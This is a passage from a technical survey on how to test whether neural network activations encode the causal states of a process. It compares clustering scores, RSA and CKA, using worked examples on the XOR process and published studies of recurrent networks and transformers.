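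The adjusted Rand index counts pairs of histories. Let P be the number of pairs that share both a state and a cluster, A the number that share a state and B the number that share a cluster. If the groups kept their sizes but their members were shuffled at random, the expected value of P would be E = AB / (N(N − 1)/2). Then

adjusted Rand = (P − E) / ((A + B)/2 − E)

Identical partitions score 1, and random agreement scores 0 on average. For large samples from the XOR process, squared shares give P/A and the other ratios. The squared shares add up to 2/9 for the five causal states and 1/2 for the next-token groups. Every pair that shares a state also shares a next-token group, so P is also 2/9 of all pairs. E is 2/9 × 1/2 = 1/9, and the index is (2/9 − 1/9) / (13/36 − 1/9) = 4/9, or about 0.44.

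The table compares five activation partitions of the marked XOR process, using long-run frequencies.

| Activation partition | Groups | Matched accuracy | Homogeneity | Completeness | V-measure | Adjusted Rand | Variation of information (bits) | Weighted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal states | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Next-token partition | 3 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
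| Position and latest symbol | 6 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Both bits kept until the XOR | 7 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Causal state and previous block | 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 2.00 | 0 |

The 20-group network gets worse blended scores than the next-token partition, although it has kept everything needed for prediction. Muškardin and colleagues avoided NMI for this reason, and here NMI is 0.73 for the 20 groups and 0.75 for the next-token partition. Variation of information gives the next-token partition and the six-group network the same distance, 1 bit. For the next-token partition, the whole bit comes from wrong merges, while for the six-group network a third of it comes from merges and two thirds from splits.

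Even homogeneity doesn't show which states a network has merged, so it has to be read alongside the table of counts. A network that merged S0 with S1 and was otherwise correct would have a homogeneity of 0.85, the same as the six-group network, which mixes T0 with T1. Both networks lose the same number of bits, but the first loses information about the symbol two steps ahead and the second about the next symbol.

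The pair counts behind the adjusted Rand index are also more informative separately than combined. P/A, the share of same-state pairs that fall in the same cluster, is 100% for the next-token partition, 87.5% for the seven groups and 62.5% for the six. The share of different-state pairs that fall in different clusters is about 64%, 100% and 96%, respectively. These two percentages measure how nearly each partition passes the same-future and different-future tests.

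### Correcting for chance

Some agreement arises by luck, and more of it when there are many clusters. Vinh and colleagues assigned data points to clusters at random, 10,000 times for each number of clusters, and compared the results with a fixed "true" clustering. The average NMI rose steadily with the number of clusters, most clearly when there were few points per cluster. The average adjusted Rand index stayed close to zero. They therefore proposed a corrected form of mutual information, known as adjusted mutual information (AMI):

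AMI = (I − E[I]) / (√(H(C)H(K)) − E[I])

E[I] is the average mutual information when the members are shuffled among groups of fixed sizes. Software may use a different average of the entropies in the denominator.

The correction can change the score a lot. If 1,000 histories from the XOR process each get their own cluster, homogeneity is 1, weighted ambiguity is 0, and completeness is about 0.23. NMI is 0.48, but AMI and the adjusted Rand index are both exactly 0, because shuffling histories among one-history clusters leaves their match with the causal states unchanged. When each cluster contains many histories, E[I] is close to zero, so AMI is almost the same as NMI.

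*Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2016) recommends the adjusted Rand index when the reference groups are large and equal in size, and AMI when they are unbalanced and some are small. By that advice, the adjusted Rand index suits a test that samples each causal state equally often. AMI would suit the simple nonunifilar source sampled at its natural frequencies, because the states with many 1s since the last 0 are very rare. Neither index distinguishes merging causal states from splitting them, so it makes sense to report homogeneity and completeness as well.

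### A test on 1,350 recurrent networks

Muškardin and colleagues ran a large-scale test of the long-standing hypothesis that hidden vectors form clusters corresponding to automaton states. They compared the clusters with the states of a regular language's minimal automaton, which are the deterministic counterpart of causal states.

The experiments used 59 languages. Five came from earlier literature, including three of the Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages. The other 54 were generated at random, 30 as automata that accept or reject strings and 24 as Moore machines, which output a symbol in every state. The machines had up to 12 states. Four types of network were trained on each language: simple recurrent networks with either tanh or ReLU units, and LSTMs and GRUs, which use gates to control what the hidden vector retains. Each type was trained in three sizes, with two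 runs per size, for a total of 1,416 networks. The analysis covers the 1,350 that classified at least 80% of test words correctly.

The researchers trained each network on 50,000 random words of 1 to 15 symbols. They then ran 2,000 validation words through the network and the automaton side by side, which gave about 10,000 different hidden vectors, each labelled with an automaton state.

They first used two linear classifiers (linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression) to test whether flat boundaries could separate the states. Unlike the clustering algorithms, these classifiers were fitted using the state labels. In the table below, n is the number of states in the minimal automaton, and "perfect" means a weighted ambiguity of zero.

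| Method | Perfect results (of 1,350) | Mean weighted ambiguity | Highest weighted ambiguity | Mean number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (uses labels) | 1,235 | 0.004 | 0.935 | 8 |
| Linear discriminant analysis (uses labels) | 1,003 | 0.009 | 0.933 | 8 |
| k-means, k = n | 49 | 0.395 | 0.929 | 8.5 |
| k-means, k = 2n | 209 | 0.200 | 0.920 | 16 |
| k-means, k = 4n | 432 | 0.068 | 0.904 | 33 |
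| k-means, k = 8n | 783 | 0.018 | 0.674 | 67 |
| DBSCAN, radius 1.5 | 639 | 0.050 | 0.939 | 99 |
| Mean shift, 1/4 of default bandwidth | 1,296 | 0.011 | 0.943 | 136 |
| Mean shift, 1/8 of default bandwidth | 1,331 | 0.005 | 0.912 | 391 |

Logistic regression separated the states perfectly in 91% of networks, while k-means with one cluster per state did so in under 4%. Most of these networks therefore distinguished the states, but their vectors did not form one compact clump per state. A linear boundary can enclose several clumps, or a stretched-out region that k-means would split in the wrong places. Separability is evidence that a network passes the different-future test, but not evidence about the same-future test.

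With k = 8n, k-means was perfect in 58% of networks. The large number of clusters does not explain this result, because each cluster held about 150 vectors on average, and random groups of that size would be nearly as mixed as the whole sample. But the worst case had an ambiguity of 0.67, and Muškardin and colleagues conclude that safety-critical applications cannot rely on clustering alone.

Mean shift looks even better than the classifiers that used the labels, but part of its success is trivial because some of its clusters were too small to mix causal states. The researchers ran it on only a quarter of the vectors, about 2,500, to save time, and at the smallest bandwidth it made up to 1,448 clusters, of which at least 396 must have contained a single vector. The researchers say that many of these clusterings hardly group anything. The results at a quarter of the default bandwidth are more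 convincing, with about 18 vectors per cluster (the sample size divided by the average number of clusters). The study measured ambiguity on the same vectors it had clustered, so both results might have been worse on held-out histories.

DBSCAN shows why ambiguity should be weighted by cluster size. With a radius of 0.25, its mean ambiguity was 0.003 when every cluster counted equally, but 0.29 when clusters were weighted by size. The unweighted mean was low because many tiny, clean clusters outnumbered a few large, mixed ones. The gap probably arose because scikit-learn gives all noise vectors the same label, so they counted as one large cluster.

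K-means with n − 1 clusters scored perfectly 42 times. If each of the n − 1 clusters contains only one state, at least one of the n states is missing, apparently because the validation words never reached it. A perfect score then leaves part of the reference partition untested.

GRUs gave the cleanest clusters of any network type, and both linear classifiers separated the states perfectly in 88% of GRUs. In the 278 GRUs whose states linear discriminant analysis separated perfectly, the ambiguity of k-means with k = 8n never exceeded 0.034. ReLU networks gave the worst clusters on average, possibly because their activations have no upper limit. During training, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96 in the examples shown.

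In a second experiment, the researchers set networks' weights by hand to implement each automaton, added noise to the weights, and then trained the networks. The hand-built design has one cluster for each combination of state and input symbol, so it is a refinement from the start. K-means with k = 8n was perfect on 90 of the 95 networks that reached 100% accuracy, and mean shift at a quarter of the default bandwidth was perfect on 93. Mean shift produced only 25 clusters on average, so its good results here did not depend on tiny clusters.

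The networks trained from scratch also seem to have learned refinements, since k-means usually needed several times as many clusters as there were states. Muškardin and colleagues checked this by turning perfect clusterings into automata, with one state per cluster and the observed moves between clusters as transitions. The automata had more states than necessary, but standard minimisation, which merges states that accept the same continuations, reduced them to the correct ones.

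Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, give an example that needs no clustering algorithm. They added noise inside a 20-unit recurrent network during training, which pushed its active units to values near +1 or −1. After training on one of the Tomita grammars, four units were active and their vectors fell into eight compact groups. From any given group, each symbol always led to the same next group. Minimising this eight-state automaton gave the five-state minimal automaton of the language. The eight groups would therefore have a homogeneity of 1 and a completeness below 1, and a one-to-one matching would leave three groups unmatched.

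The transitions between clusters are a useful check because they need no reference labels. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) clusters the activations of recurrent networks with k-means and treats a cluster as needing a split if the same input leads from it to different outputs or different clusters. The last step of CSSR is similar, but it works on histories instead of activations. Such a conflict can mean that the cluster has merged activations with different futures, but it can also arise when the next activations belong to a single causal state that the algorithm has split into two clusters.

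### Clusters in transformers

Research on transformers has used parts of this procedure, often with reference labels other than causal states. *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering* (2024) applied k-means to the hidden vectors at the last input token and compared the clusters with the inputs' task labels, which the model never saw during training. The adjusted Rand index and AMI were high late in training, and the pattern also appeared in models with hidden vectors of 32 and 2,048 dimensions. This shows that transformer activations can form clusters that k-means finds without labels. Unlike a causal state, which changes with almost every symbol, the task stays fixed throughout an input.

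*The belief-action gap in language model agents* found much weaker agreement in a large language model. The paper's 12 k-means clusters had an NMI of 0.131 with labels for the function of each reasoning sentence, such as reading the environment or solving the problem. With 20,366 sentences, chance would add almost nothing to this score. But because NMI combines two kinds of mismatch, the score doesn't show whether the clusters mixed different functions or split each function among several clusters.

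Two studies of transformers do use automaton states as the reference, but without clustering. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* trained a linear classifier to read the automaton's state from the activations. The states were linearly separable for two languages that the transformers had learned perfectly, but intermixed for a third, on which the best accuracy was 98.3%. As with the recurrent networks, this tests only whether the activations keep different states apart.

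*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares the sets of feedforward neurons that two prompts activate, dividing the number of neurons active for both by the number active for either. This overlap is the "compression" score if the prompts lead to the same state, and 1 minus the overlap is the "distinction" score if they lead to different states. The paper concludes that transformers which write out intermediate steps recover the automaton. The scores don't measure how strongly neurons are active, so two states that activate the same neurons at different strengths would look the same.

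X comes closest to the full procedure, but it uses the generator's hidden states as the reference rather than the causal states. Its main score compares the transitions between clusters with the transitions between hidden states. It fixes the number of clusters at four, the number of hidden states, so the clustering cannot show whether the network divides those states more finely.

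## Comparing distances with representational similarity analysis and CKA

Clustering methods must group the activations before computing a score. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), from neuroscience, and centered kernel alignment (CKA), its closest counterpart in machine learning, are common methods that skip this step. Each uses the distances or similarities between all pairs of activations to compute one number for how well their geometry agrees with a reference. This number can be high for a network that merges causal states and low for one that matches them perfectly, so it is a poor substitute for the two tests.

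### RSA step by step

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, set out the method for brain recordings. Applied to causal states, it has four steps:

1. Record one activation for each of n histories and compute the distance between every two activations. This gives a symmetric table with zeros on the diagonal and n(n − 1)/2 distinct entries.
2. Build a reference table for the same pairs. A binary reference has 0 for two histories in the same causal state and 1 for two histories in different states. A graded reference has the distance between their distributions over futures.
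3. Compute a rank correlation between the entries of the two tables.
4. Shuffle the histories in one table many times, recompute the correlation each time, and see how often it is as high as the real one.

The distance chosen in the first step can hide a difference between causal states. Correlation distance, a popular choice, is 1 minus the correlation between two activations across the network's units. It is zero whenever one activation is a positive multiple of the other, so causal states whose activation vectors differ only in length would look identical. Euclidean distance is safer here because it is zero only when the activations are equal.

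Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations because a reference usually predicts only the order of the distances. With a binary reference, most entries are tied, so the treatment of ties matters. Kendall's τ_A is the number of pairs of entries that both tables put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. When Nili and colleagues simulated data from a known model, Spearman's correlation ranked two simplified models with only a few categories above the true one, while τ_A ranked the true model first. τ_A is slow to compute, so Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) offer a faster alternative, ρ_a, in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*.

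Because of the ties, τ_A can't reach 1 with a binary reference. In the marked XOR process, 2/9 of pairs of histories share a causal state, so the highest possible value is 2 × 2/9 × 7/9, or about 0.35. Dividing τ_A by this maximum makes it clearer, because the result is the probability that a random same-state pair is closer together than a random different-state pair, minus the probability that it is farther apart.

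The last step shuffles histories rather than distances because the distances are not independent. Each history is part of n − 1 distances, so changing its activation changes all of them. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* gives this reason for its test, which used 10,000 shuffles. The test needs at least seven items, because six have only 720 possible orderings, and the toolbox by Nili and colleagues requires 20 items.

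A significant result means only that the two tables are related in some way. In the XOR process, a network that encoded only the latest symbol would get 0.16 of the maximum, which is significant with enough histories, because every history in S0 ends in 0 and every history in S1 ends in 1. A stricter test shuffles only among histories with the same length and last symbol. Here, that shuffle can exchange only histories in T0 with histories in T1, so it tests whether the network has computed the XOR.

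Researchers who want the result to hold for new histories and new training runs have to resample both. Schütt and colleagues show that resampling two factors together counts the variance from noise three times. Their corrected variance is 2(V₁ + V₂) − V₁₂, where V₁ and V₂ are the variances from resampling each factor alone and V₁₂ is the variance from resampling both. Their factors are subjects and stimuli, which would correspond here to trained networks and histories.

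### Comparing two candidate partitions

In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) used RSA to test which of two partitions a network's activations match, which is close to the question about causal states. They trained two networks to find the goal in a maze with six successive left-or-right choices. The first partition grouped positions that are equivalent under a symmetry of the maze, and the second grouped positions with the same best action. The networks had the same architecture apart from their output layers, but one learned with DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and the other with PPO, which adjusts the choice of action directly.

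For each partition, the researchers compared the average cosine similarity of pairs within the same group with the average over all pairs. DQN represented symmetric positions alike but not positions with the same best action, and PPO did the reverse. A third algorithm, which estimates values like DQN but collects its data like PPO, showed the same pattern as DQN, so the learning objective seems to cause the difference.

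Halvagal and colleagues also checked how much the two partitions overlap. They found that 2.4% of pairs were symmetric and 30% shared a best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also shared a best action, but only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were symmetric. The overlap therefore made some similarity between same-action positions in DQN unavoidable, but it could not explain the PPO result.

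The same check is essential for causal states because they overlap heavily with the next-token partition. In the XOR process, 44% of the pairs in the same next-token group share a causal state. The informative pairs are the 28% of all pairs that have the same next-token odds but different causal states. Averaging over all pairs mixes these with many easier ones.

### Linear CKA and its invariances

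CKA starts from similarities rather than distances. Let X be a table with one row per history and one column per unit of the network. Let Y be the one-hot table of causal states, with one column per state and a 1 in each row to mark that history's state. Subtract the mean from every column of both. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the formula for linear CKA as

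CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent form uses K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, which contain the dot products between every two histories:

CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(K²) tr(L²))

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The numerator is proportional to the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence. Other kernels (measures of similarity between two vectors) can replace the dot product.

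CKA and RSA are closely related. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) uses the same centered similarity tables as CKA, but measures the distance between them instead of taking their normalised product. This distance is proportional to the distance between two centered tables of squared Euclidean distances, so the paper's results also apply to one form of RSA.

Linear CKA stays the same when the activations are rotated or all multiplied by the same number, but it changes when some directions are stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity to stretching. They proved that a score unaffected by any invertible linear transformation gives the same result for every full-rank representation with at least as many units as examples. They also found that the large directions of variation are similar in networks trained from different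 starting weights, which suggests that the scale of a direction is informative.

A partition is invariant to a much broader range of transformations. Any one-to-one transformation of the activations, linear or not, keeps equal activations equal and different ones different. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) shows the difference with discrete data. When a transformation permuted the bits of a code, which is a kind of rotation, CKA was 1 and the mutual information was complete. When the transformation relabelled the symbols nonlinearly without losing information, mutual information still detected the relationship but CKA did not.

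### Small samples and the correction

The formula above is biased upward in small samples because it compares each history with itself as well as with the others. For five equally common states and random activations from a layer of 512 units, the expected score is about 0.45 with 20 histories, which could be mistaken for a moderate match, and about 0.04 with 1,000.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show the problem in random matrices and in brain data. They compared a random 1,024-by-1,024 matrix with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Plain CKA rose towards 1 as the number of columns grew, although the matrices were unrelated. They also compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same images. For magnetic recordings,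 plain CKA was as high after they shuffled the images as before. Corrected CKA was zero for shuffled and random data, and slightly above zero only for the functional MRI recordings in their true order.

The correction removes the comparisons of each history with itself. Set the diagonals of the uncentered tables K and L to zero, and call the results K̃ and L̃. With 1 for a column of ones, the unbiased estimate of HSIC is

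(1/(n(n − 3))) × [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2/(n − 2)) 1ᵀK̃L̃1]

Substituting this for the numerator and for both terms of the denominator gives debiased CKA, which ranges from −1 to 1. A small bias remains because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not unbiased, and Xiong and colleagues prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator. The square of their own distance does have one, and its error doesn't grow with the dimension of the inputs. However, the distance depends on the scale of the activations, so the researcher would have to choose a scale before comparing the activations with state labels.

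Leaving out units biases CKA in the other direction. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA can be close to zero for two perfectly aligned populations when the number of recorded units is small compared with the dimensionality of the activity. Brain researchers can't avoid leaving out units, but anyone testing an artificial network can record the whole layer.

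### Why neither score tests a partition

CKA against one-hot labels equals 1 only when the centered tables K and L are proportional. These tables determine all the distances between histories. In the one-hot table, two histories are at distance 0 if they share a causal state and √2 if they don't. A score of 1 therefore requires the histories in each causal state to collapse to a single point, and all these points to be equally far apart. The two tests also require a single point for each state, but these points only need to be distinct.

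Suppose that k states are equally common and that each has collapsed to a point. All the non-zero eigenvalues of L are then equal, and the formula simplifies to

CKA = √(D/(k − 1)), with D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the centered K. D is called the participation ratio and measures roughly how many dimensions the points are spread over. For five states on a line, D = 1 and the score is √(1/4) = 0.5, wherever on the line they are.

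Suppose the network wrongly merges two of the five states and places the four points in orthogonal directions, equally far from the origin. The eigenvalues of the centered K sum to 3.6, and their squares sum to 4.56. D is therefore 3.6²/4.56, or about 2.84, and the score is about 0.84. The table includes this layout and others, and gives RSA as a share of its maximum for a binary reference.

| Layout of five equally common states | Matches the causal states? | Linear CKA | RSA |
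|---|---|---|---|
| Five points equally far apart | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Regular pentagon | yes | 0.71 | 1 |
| Five points on a line | yes | 0.50 | 1 |
| Two states merged, four points at right angles | no | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Four states merged, two points in all | no | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Linear CKA ranks the network with a wrong merge above two perfect matches. It also can't distinguish a perfect match on a line from a network that separates only one state from the other four.

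RSA orders these layouts correctly because ranks don't depend on the spacing. If the RSA score reaches its maximum, every same-state pair is closer than every different-state pair, so some distance threshold reproduces the reference partition. Below the maximum, the score doesn't show which test has failed. It is also insensitive to rare states. If two states each account for 1% of the histories, merging them affects only 0.02% of the pairs.

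The next table uses the XOR process again, at its long-run frequencies. Each group of histories has its own activation, and these activations are all equally far apart.

| Activation partition | Different-future test | Same-future test | Linear CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal states | pass | pass | 1 | 1 |
| Both bits kept until the XOR | pass | fail | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Causal state and previous block | pass | fail | 0.44 | 0.25 |
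| Next-token partition | fail | pass | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Position and latest symbol | fail | fail | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The network that also stores the previous block ranks last on both scores, as it did on some of the blended clustering scores. The CKA and RSA results also depend on the layout of the activations. If the network stores the previous block in separate directions, at 30% of the scale it uses for the causal state, the activation partition has the same 20 groups, but CKA rises from 0.44 to 0.995 and RSA from 0.25 to its maximum.

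An RBF kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), makes CKA less dependent on spacing. It gives two activations at distance d a similarity near 1 if d is much smaller than σ and near 0 if d is much larger. For five evenly spaced points on a line, with σ equal to half the spacing, CKA rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The network with two merged states stays at about 0.84 when σ is small, so the two networks are now ranked correctly. But σ now acts as a tolerance, and the experimenter has to justify its value. Refinements that σ is small enough to distinguish still lower the score, as they do in the second table.

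### Graded references for a continuum of beliefs

A binary reference can't distinguish networks when every history has its own causal state, as in the Mess3 process, because all the off-diagonal entries are then 1 and τ_A is always zero. Plain CKA against one-hot labels is worse, because it can score random activations above exact belief states. With 1,000 histories, a network that stored those belief states in a plane would score below 0.05, since D can't exceed 2 and k − 1 is 999, while random activations from 512 units would score about 0.58.

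The binary table also treats small and large differences in the probabilities of future symbols alike. If the three hidden states start out equally likely, the next symbol is A with probability 0.756 after the history AA, 0.765 after AAA and 0.122 after BB. All three histories belong to different causal states, but a network that places AA close to AAA and far from BB represents the process sensibly, and this counts in its favor under a graded reference.

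For RSA, the reference table can hold the total variation distance between each pair of distributions over futures, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For CKA, the rows of Y can be the belief states, as long as different beliefs give different distributions over futures.

The distances depend on the horizon, which is the number of future symbols they cover. In the XOR process, over the next two symbols, S0 and S1 are at distance 1, as are T0 and T1, and all other pairs are at distance 1/2. Over five symbols, S and S0 are at distance 3/4. As the horizon grows, every pair approaches distance 1 because a long enough future shows where the blocks begin. The graded table therefore approaches the binary one, so researchers have to report the horizon with the score.

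A good graded score is evidence that states with similar futures have similar activations, which neither test requires. A network with five equally spaced activations for the five states of the XOR process passes both tests but doesn't reproduce the two-symbol distances.

### Differences in small directions

Both scores can miss a distinction between causal states if it lies in a direction in which the activations vary little. If the activations contain no noise, separating the two merged states in the five-state network by a seventh of the distance between the others lets the network pass the different-future test, but raises its CKA only from 0.843 to 0.848. RSA detects this split because it uses only the order of the distances. But if the activations vary somewhat within each state, same-state pairs could easily be farther apart than the two states are, and RSA would miss the split too.

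CKA is especially insensitive because it squares the similarities. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that the effect on CKA of changing one principal component (a direction of variation in the data) grows with the square of that component's variance. For the normalized Bures similarity, a related score, the effect grows only in proportion to the variance.

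*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest, and tracked how well a simple classifier could still extract information from the rest. CKA didn't change detectably until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation onto the other and measures the remaining gap, changed detectably when about 85% of the components were gone and accuracy was 70%.

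*Geometric Stability* (2026) found the same insensitivity in newer experiments. With only the 300 largest components kept, CKA with the original representations was still 0.972 for vision models and 0.993 for language models. If the discarded components held the information that separates S0 from S1, CKA would barely drop when they were removed.

Large but irrelevant variation can instead lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong noise to one of two otherwise identical representations reduces their CKA to at most about √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the clean representation and P is the number of inputs. A network could therefore score close to zero if it encodes the causal state cleanly in low-variance directions but keeps many other details of the past in high-variance ones.

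### The reliability critique of 2022

By 2022, researchers had used CKA to draw conclusions about wide networks, vision transformers and forgetting during training. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, then showed how easily the score can change while a network's behaviour stays the same. They proved a formula for what happens when some of the activations all move by the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, the CKA between the original and the modified set tends to

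(ρ/(1 − ρ)) × (‖mean of the unmoved points‖² / mean squared length of all points) × √D

where ρ is the share of points that stay in place and D is the participation ratio of the original set. The limit can be low even when a simple classifier separates the groups as well as before. For five equally common and equally spaced states, moving one state very far away reduces CKA from 1 to 0.5, although the partition is unchanged.

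In their first experiment, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two separate cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. CKA fell below 0.2 with the linear kernel and with RBF kernels of the usual width, but did not change with a much narrower RBF kernel, whose σ was 0.2 times the median distance. They regard such narrow kernels as less informative because they capture only very local relationships. But local relationships are the relevant ones when testing whether activations coincide.

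They repeated the test on an image classifier, using its activations for 10,000 training images. Moving one class's activations away from the others, without crossing the boundaries between classes, drove CKA to almost zero. Moving a single image's activations far enough did the same.

Next, they trained a classifier to change the CKA values between its layers while preserving its outputs. Its accuracy was 85.9% at the start, 85.5% after they maximised the similarity between all layers, and 85.4% after they minimised it. They also made the table of CKA values look like a Christmas tree or a carrot with little loss of accuracy.

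Davari and colleagues did not recommend giving up CKA, and noted that some of these transformations may not occur in many applications. They advised researchers to use several measures, to state what kind of similarity each captures, and to add simpler methods such as Procrustes distance and plots of the activations. For causal states, Procrustes distance shares one of CKA's limitations, because it also depends on how the points are spaced.

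### Symmetries in the inputs

The 2022 critique relied on transformations that the researchers had chosen or trained for. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that ordinary training can produce the same problem when the inputs have a symmetry.

Their simplest example encodes a direction on a circle with four units, whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each unit responds most strongly to its preferred direction. Turning all four preferred directions by the same angle φ changes nothing important, because a linear readout can still recover the encoded direction exactly. But the similarity between the responses to two test directions at right angles is sin φ cos φ, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. RSA and CKA are both sensitive to this turn because it is not equivalent to rotating the activations.

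They then trained 1,000 small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it, on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. The hidden units' preferred angles were again spread around the circle, with a different offset in each network. The offset had no clear effect on the reconstruction error (correlation 0.03), but the CKA between two networks fell steeply as the difference between their offsets grew (correlation −0.91).

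Having many units with broad responses reduces the effect, but training can undo this: noisy training aligned 15 units into four groups, and a penalty on activity silenced all but four of the 15. The researchers suggest measures that ignore the symmetry, perhaps based on distances within the space of inputs. These measures require knowing the symmetry or the entire input distribution, which is rarely possible for natural data.

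Researchers can compute reference distances from the process when they choose the process themselves. Mess3, for example, has the same probabilities if we permute the letters A, B and C. Two networks that differ only by such a relabelling can look different when compared with each other, but they get the same score against the reference if the tested histories include every relabelled version of each history. Testing all sequences of a given length meets this condition. The score stays the same because relabelling doesn't change the reference distances and so only rearranges the entries in the sum.

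### Where the scores are useful

A graded score suits processes with a continuum of beliefs, such as Mess3. A useful baseline is to compute the same score between the activations and a reference built from the last symbol or the next-symbol probabilities, since either may explain much of the agreement between activations and beliefs.

CKA is also useful for comparing layers. Kornblith and colleagues found that it could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights, where earlier measures failed. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, 2026) still uses it for this purpose, alongside a measure based on shared nearest neighbours. In a transformer, computing a debiased score for every layer, with the same histories and reference, can suggest where information about the causal state becomes prominent.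 But the score may also rise from one layer to the next because the spacing of the activations changes, so layers with low scores may still contain that information.

The scores can therefore help decide which layers to examine first with a pairwise test of same-state and different-state distances. In that test, the closest different-state pairs are candidates for wrong merges, and the most distant same-state pairs are candidates for unnecessary splits.

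## When a network merges histories with different futures

Next-symbol training scores a network only on its next-symbol probabilities. In the marked XOR process, these are the same for states S, S0 and S1, so a network can give histories from all three states the same activation at the point where it makes its forecast without making that forecast worse. The difference between the states matters one or two symbols later, and whether the network can still recover it at that point depends largely on its architecture.

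### What a recurrent network has to carry forward

A recurrent network must separate S0 from S1 to predict perfectly, and the same argument applies to any process. Suppose that histories u and v have different futures. Let wa be a shortest string whose probability differs after u and v, where a is its last symbol. Because w is shorter, it has the same probability after both histories, and this probability can't be zero, or wa would also have probability zero after both. The probability of a must therefore differ between uw and vw. If the network had the same hidden state after u and v, it would also have the same hidden state after uw and vw, so it would give a the same probability in both cases and be wrong in at least one. A recurrent network that predicts perfectly at every step therefore passes the different-future test.

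This holds for the full hidden state, which is everything the network passes to the next step. In an LSTM that includes the cell state (its internal memory) and the output vector, and in a network with several recurrent layers it includes all of them. The top layer can merge S0 with S1 if a lower layer keeps them apart, so a researcher who clusters only the top layer may find a wrong merge that the network as a whole doesn't make. Also, because training sequences end, only the next symbol counts at the last position, and a network that keeps track of position could drop information about later symbols there.

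Few trained networks predict perfectly, so it also matters how much a merge raises the loss. Merging S0 with S1 turns the third bit of every block into a guess, which raises the loss from 2/3 of a bit per symbol to 1 bit. In the simple nonunifilar source, merging all histories with ten or more 1s since the last 0 adds less than a millionth of a bit per symbol. These histories make up only about 0.6% of the total, and the probability that the next symbol is 0 varies among them only from 0.455 to 0.5. Training is therefore unlikely to undo this merge.

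### What a transformer can leave out

A transformer can attend to earlier positions, so its later forecasts don't depend on a single summary of the past. The last layer's activation at a position affects only the forecast there, so it can merge S, S0 and S1 without making any forecast worse. Later positions can use activations from the earlier layers, but they can also use the original symbols.

Suppose a process emits blocks of three fair bits followed by their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and the position in the block is always known. After two bits, the causal state is the parity of those two bits, and a recurrent network has to store it. A transformer can instead compute the parity from all three bits once the third arrives. After two bits it only has to predict a fair bit, so its activation can reflect just the position and the latest symbol. The histories 00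 and 10 then have the same activation in every layer although their futures differ, and every next-symbol prediction is still optimal.

Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require the layers at one position to jointly contain the full causal state, although Shai and colleagues had hypothesised that they do. Training may still lead to that arrangement, but only experiments can show whether it does. The two-bit XOR process is a fairly easy test because S0 histories end in 0 and S1 histories end in 1, so the first layer separates the two states just by encoding the latest symbol.

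### What the last layer tends to merge

In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) derive what long training does to the activation just before the output. They replace the network with freely adjustable vectors, one h for each distinct context (their word for a history) and one w for each token. The dot product of w and h is the token's score in that context. They minimise the usual loss plus a small penalty on the length of the vectors, then shrink the penalty to zero as a stand-in for long training.

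In this limit the table of scores has two parts. One grows without bound and depends only on which tokens can follow each context. The other stays finite and encodes how probable those tokens are. For any two tokens z and z′ that can both follow context j,

(w_z − w_z′) · h_j = log(p_j(z) / p_j(z′))

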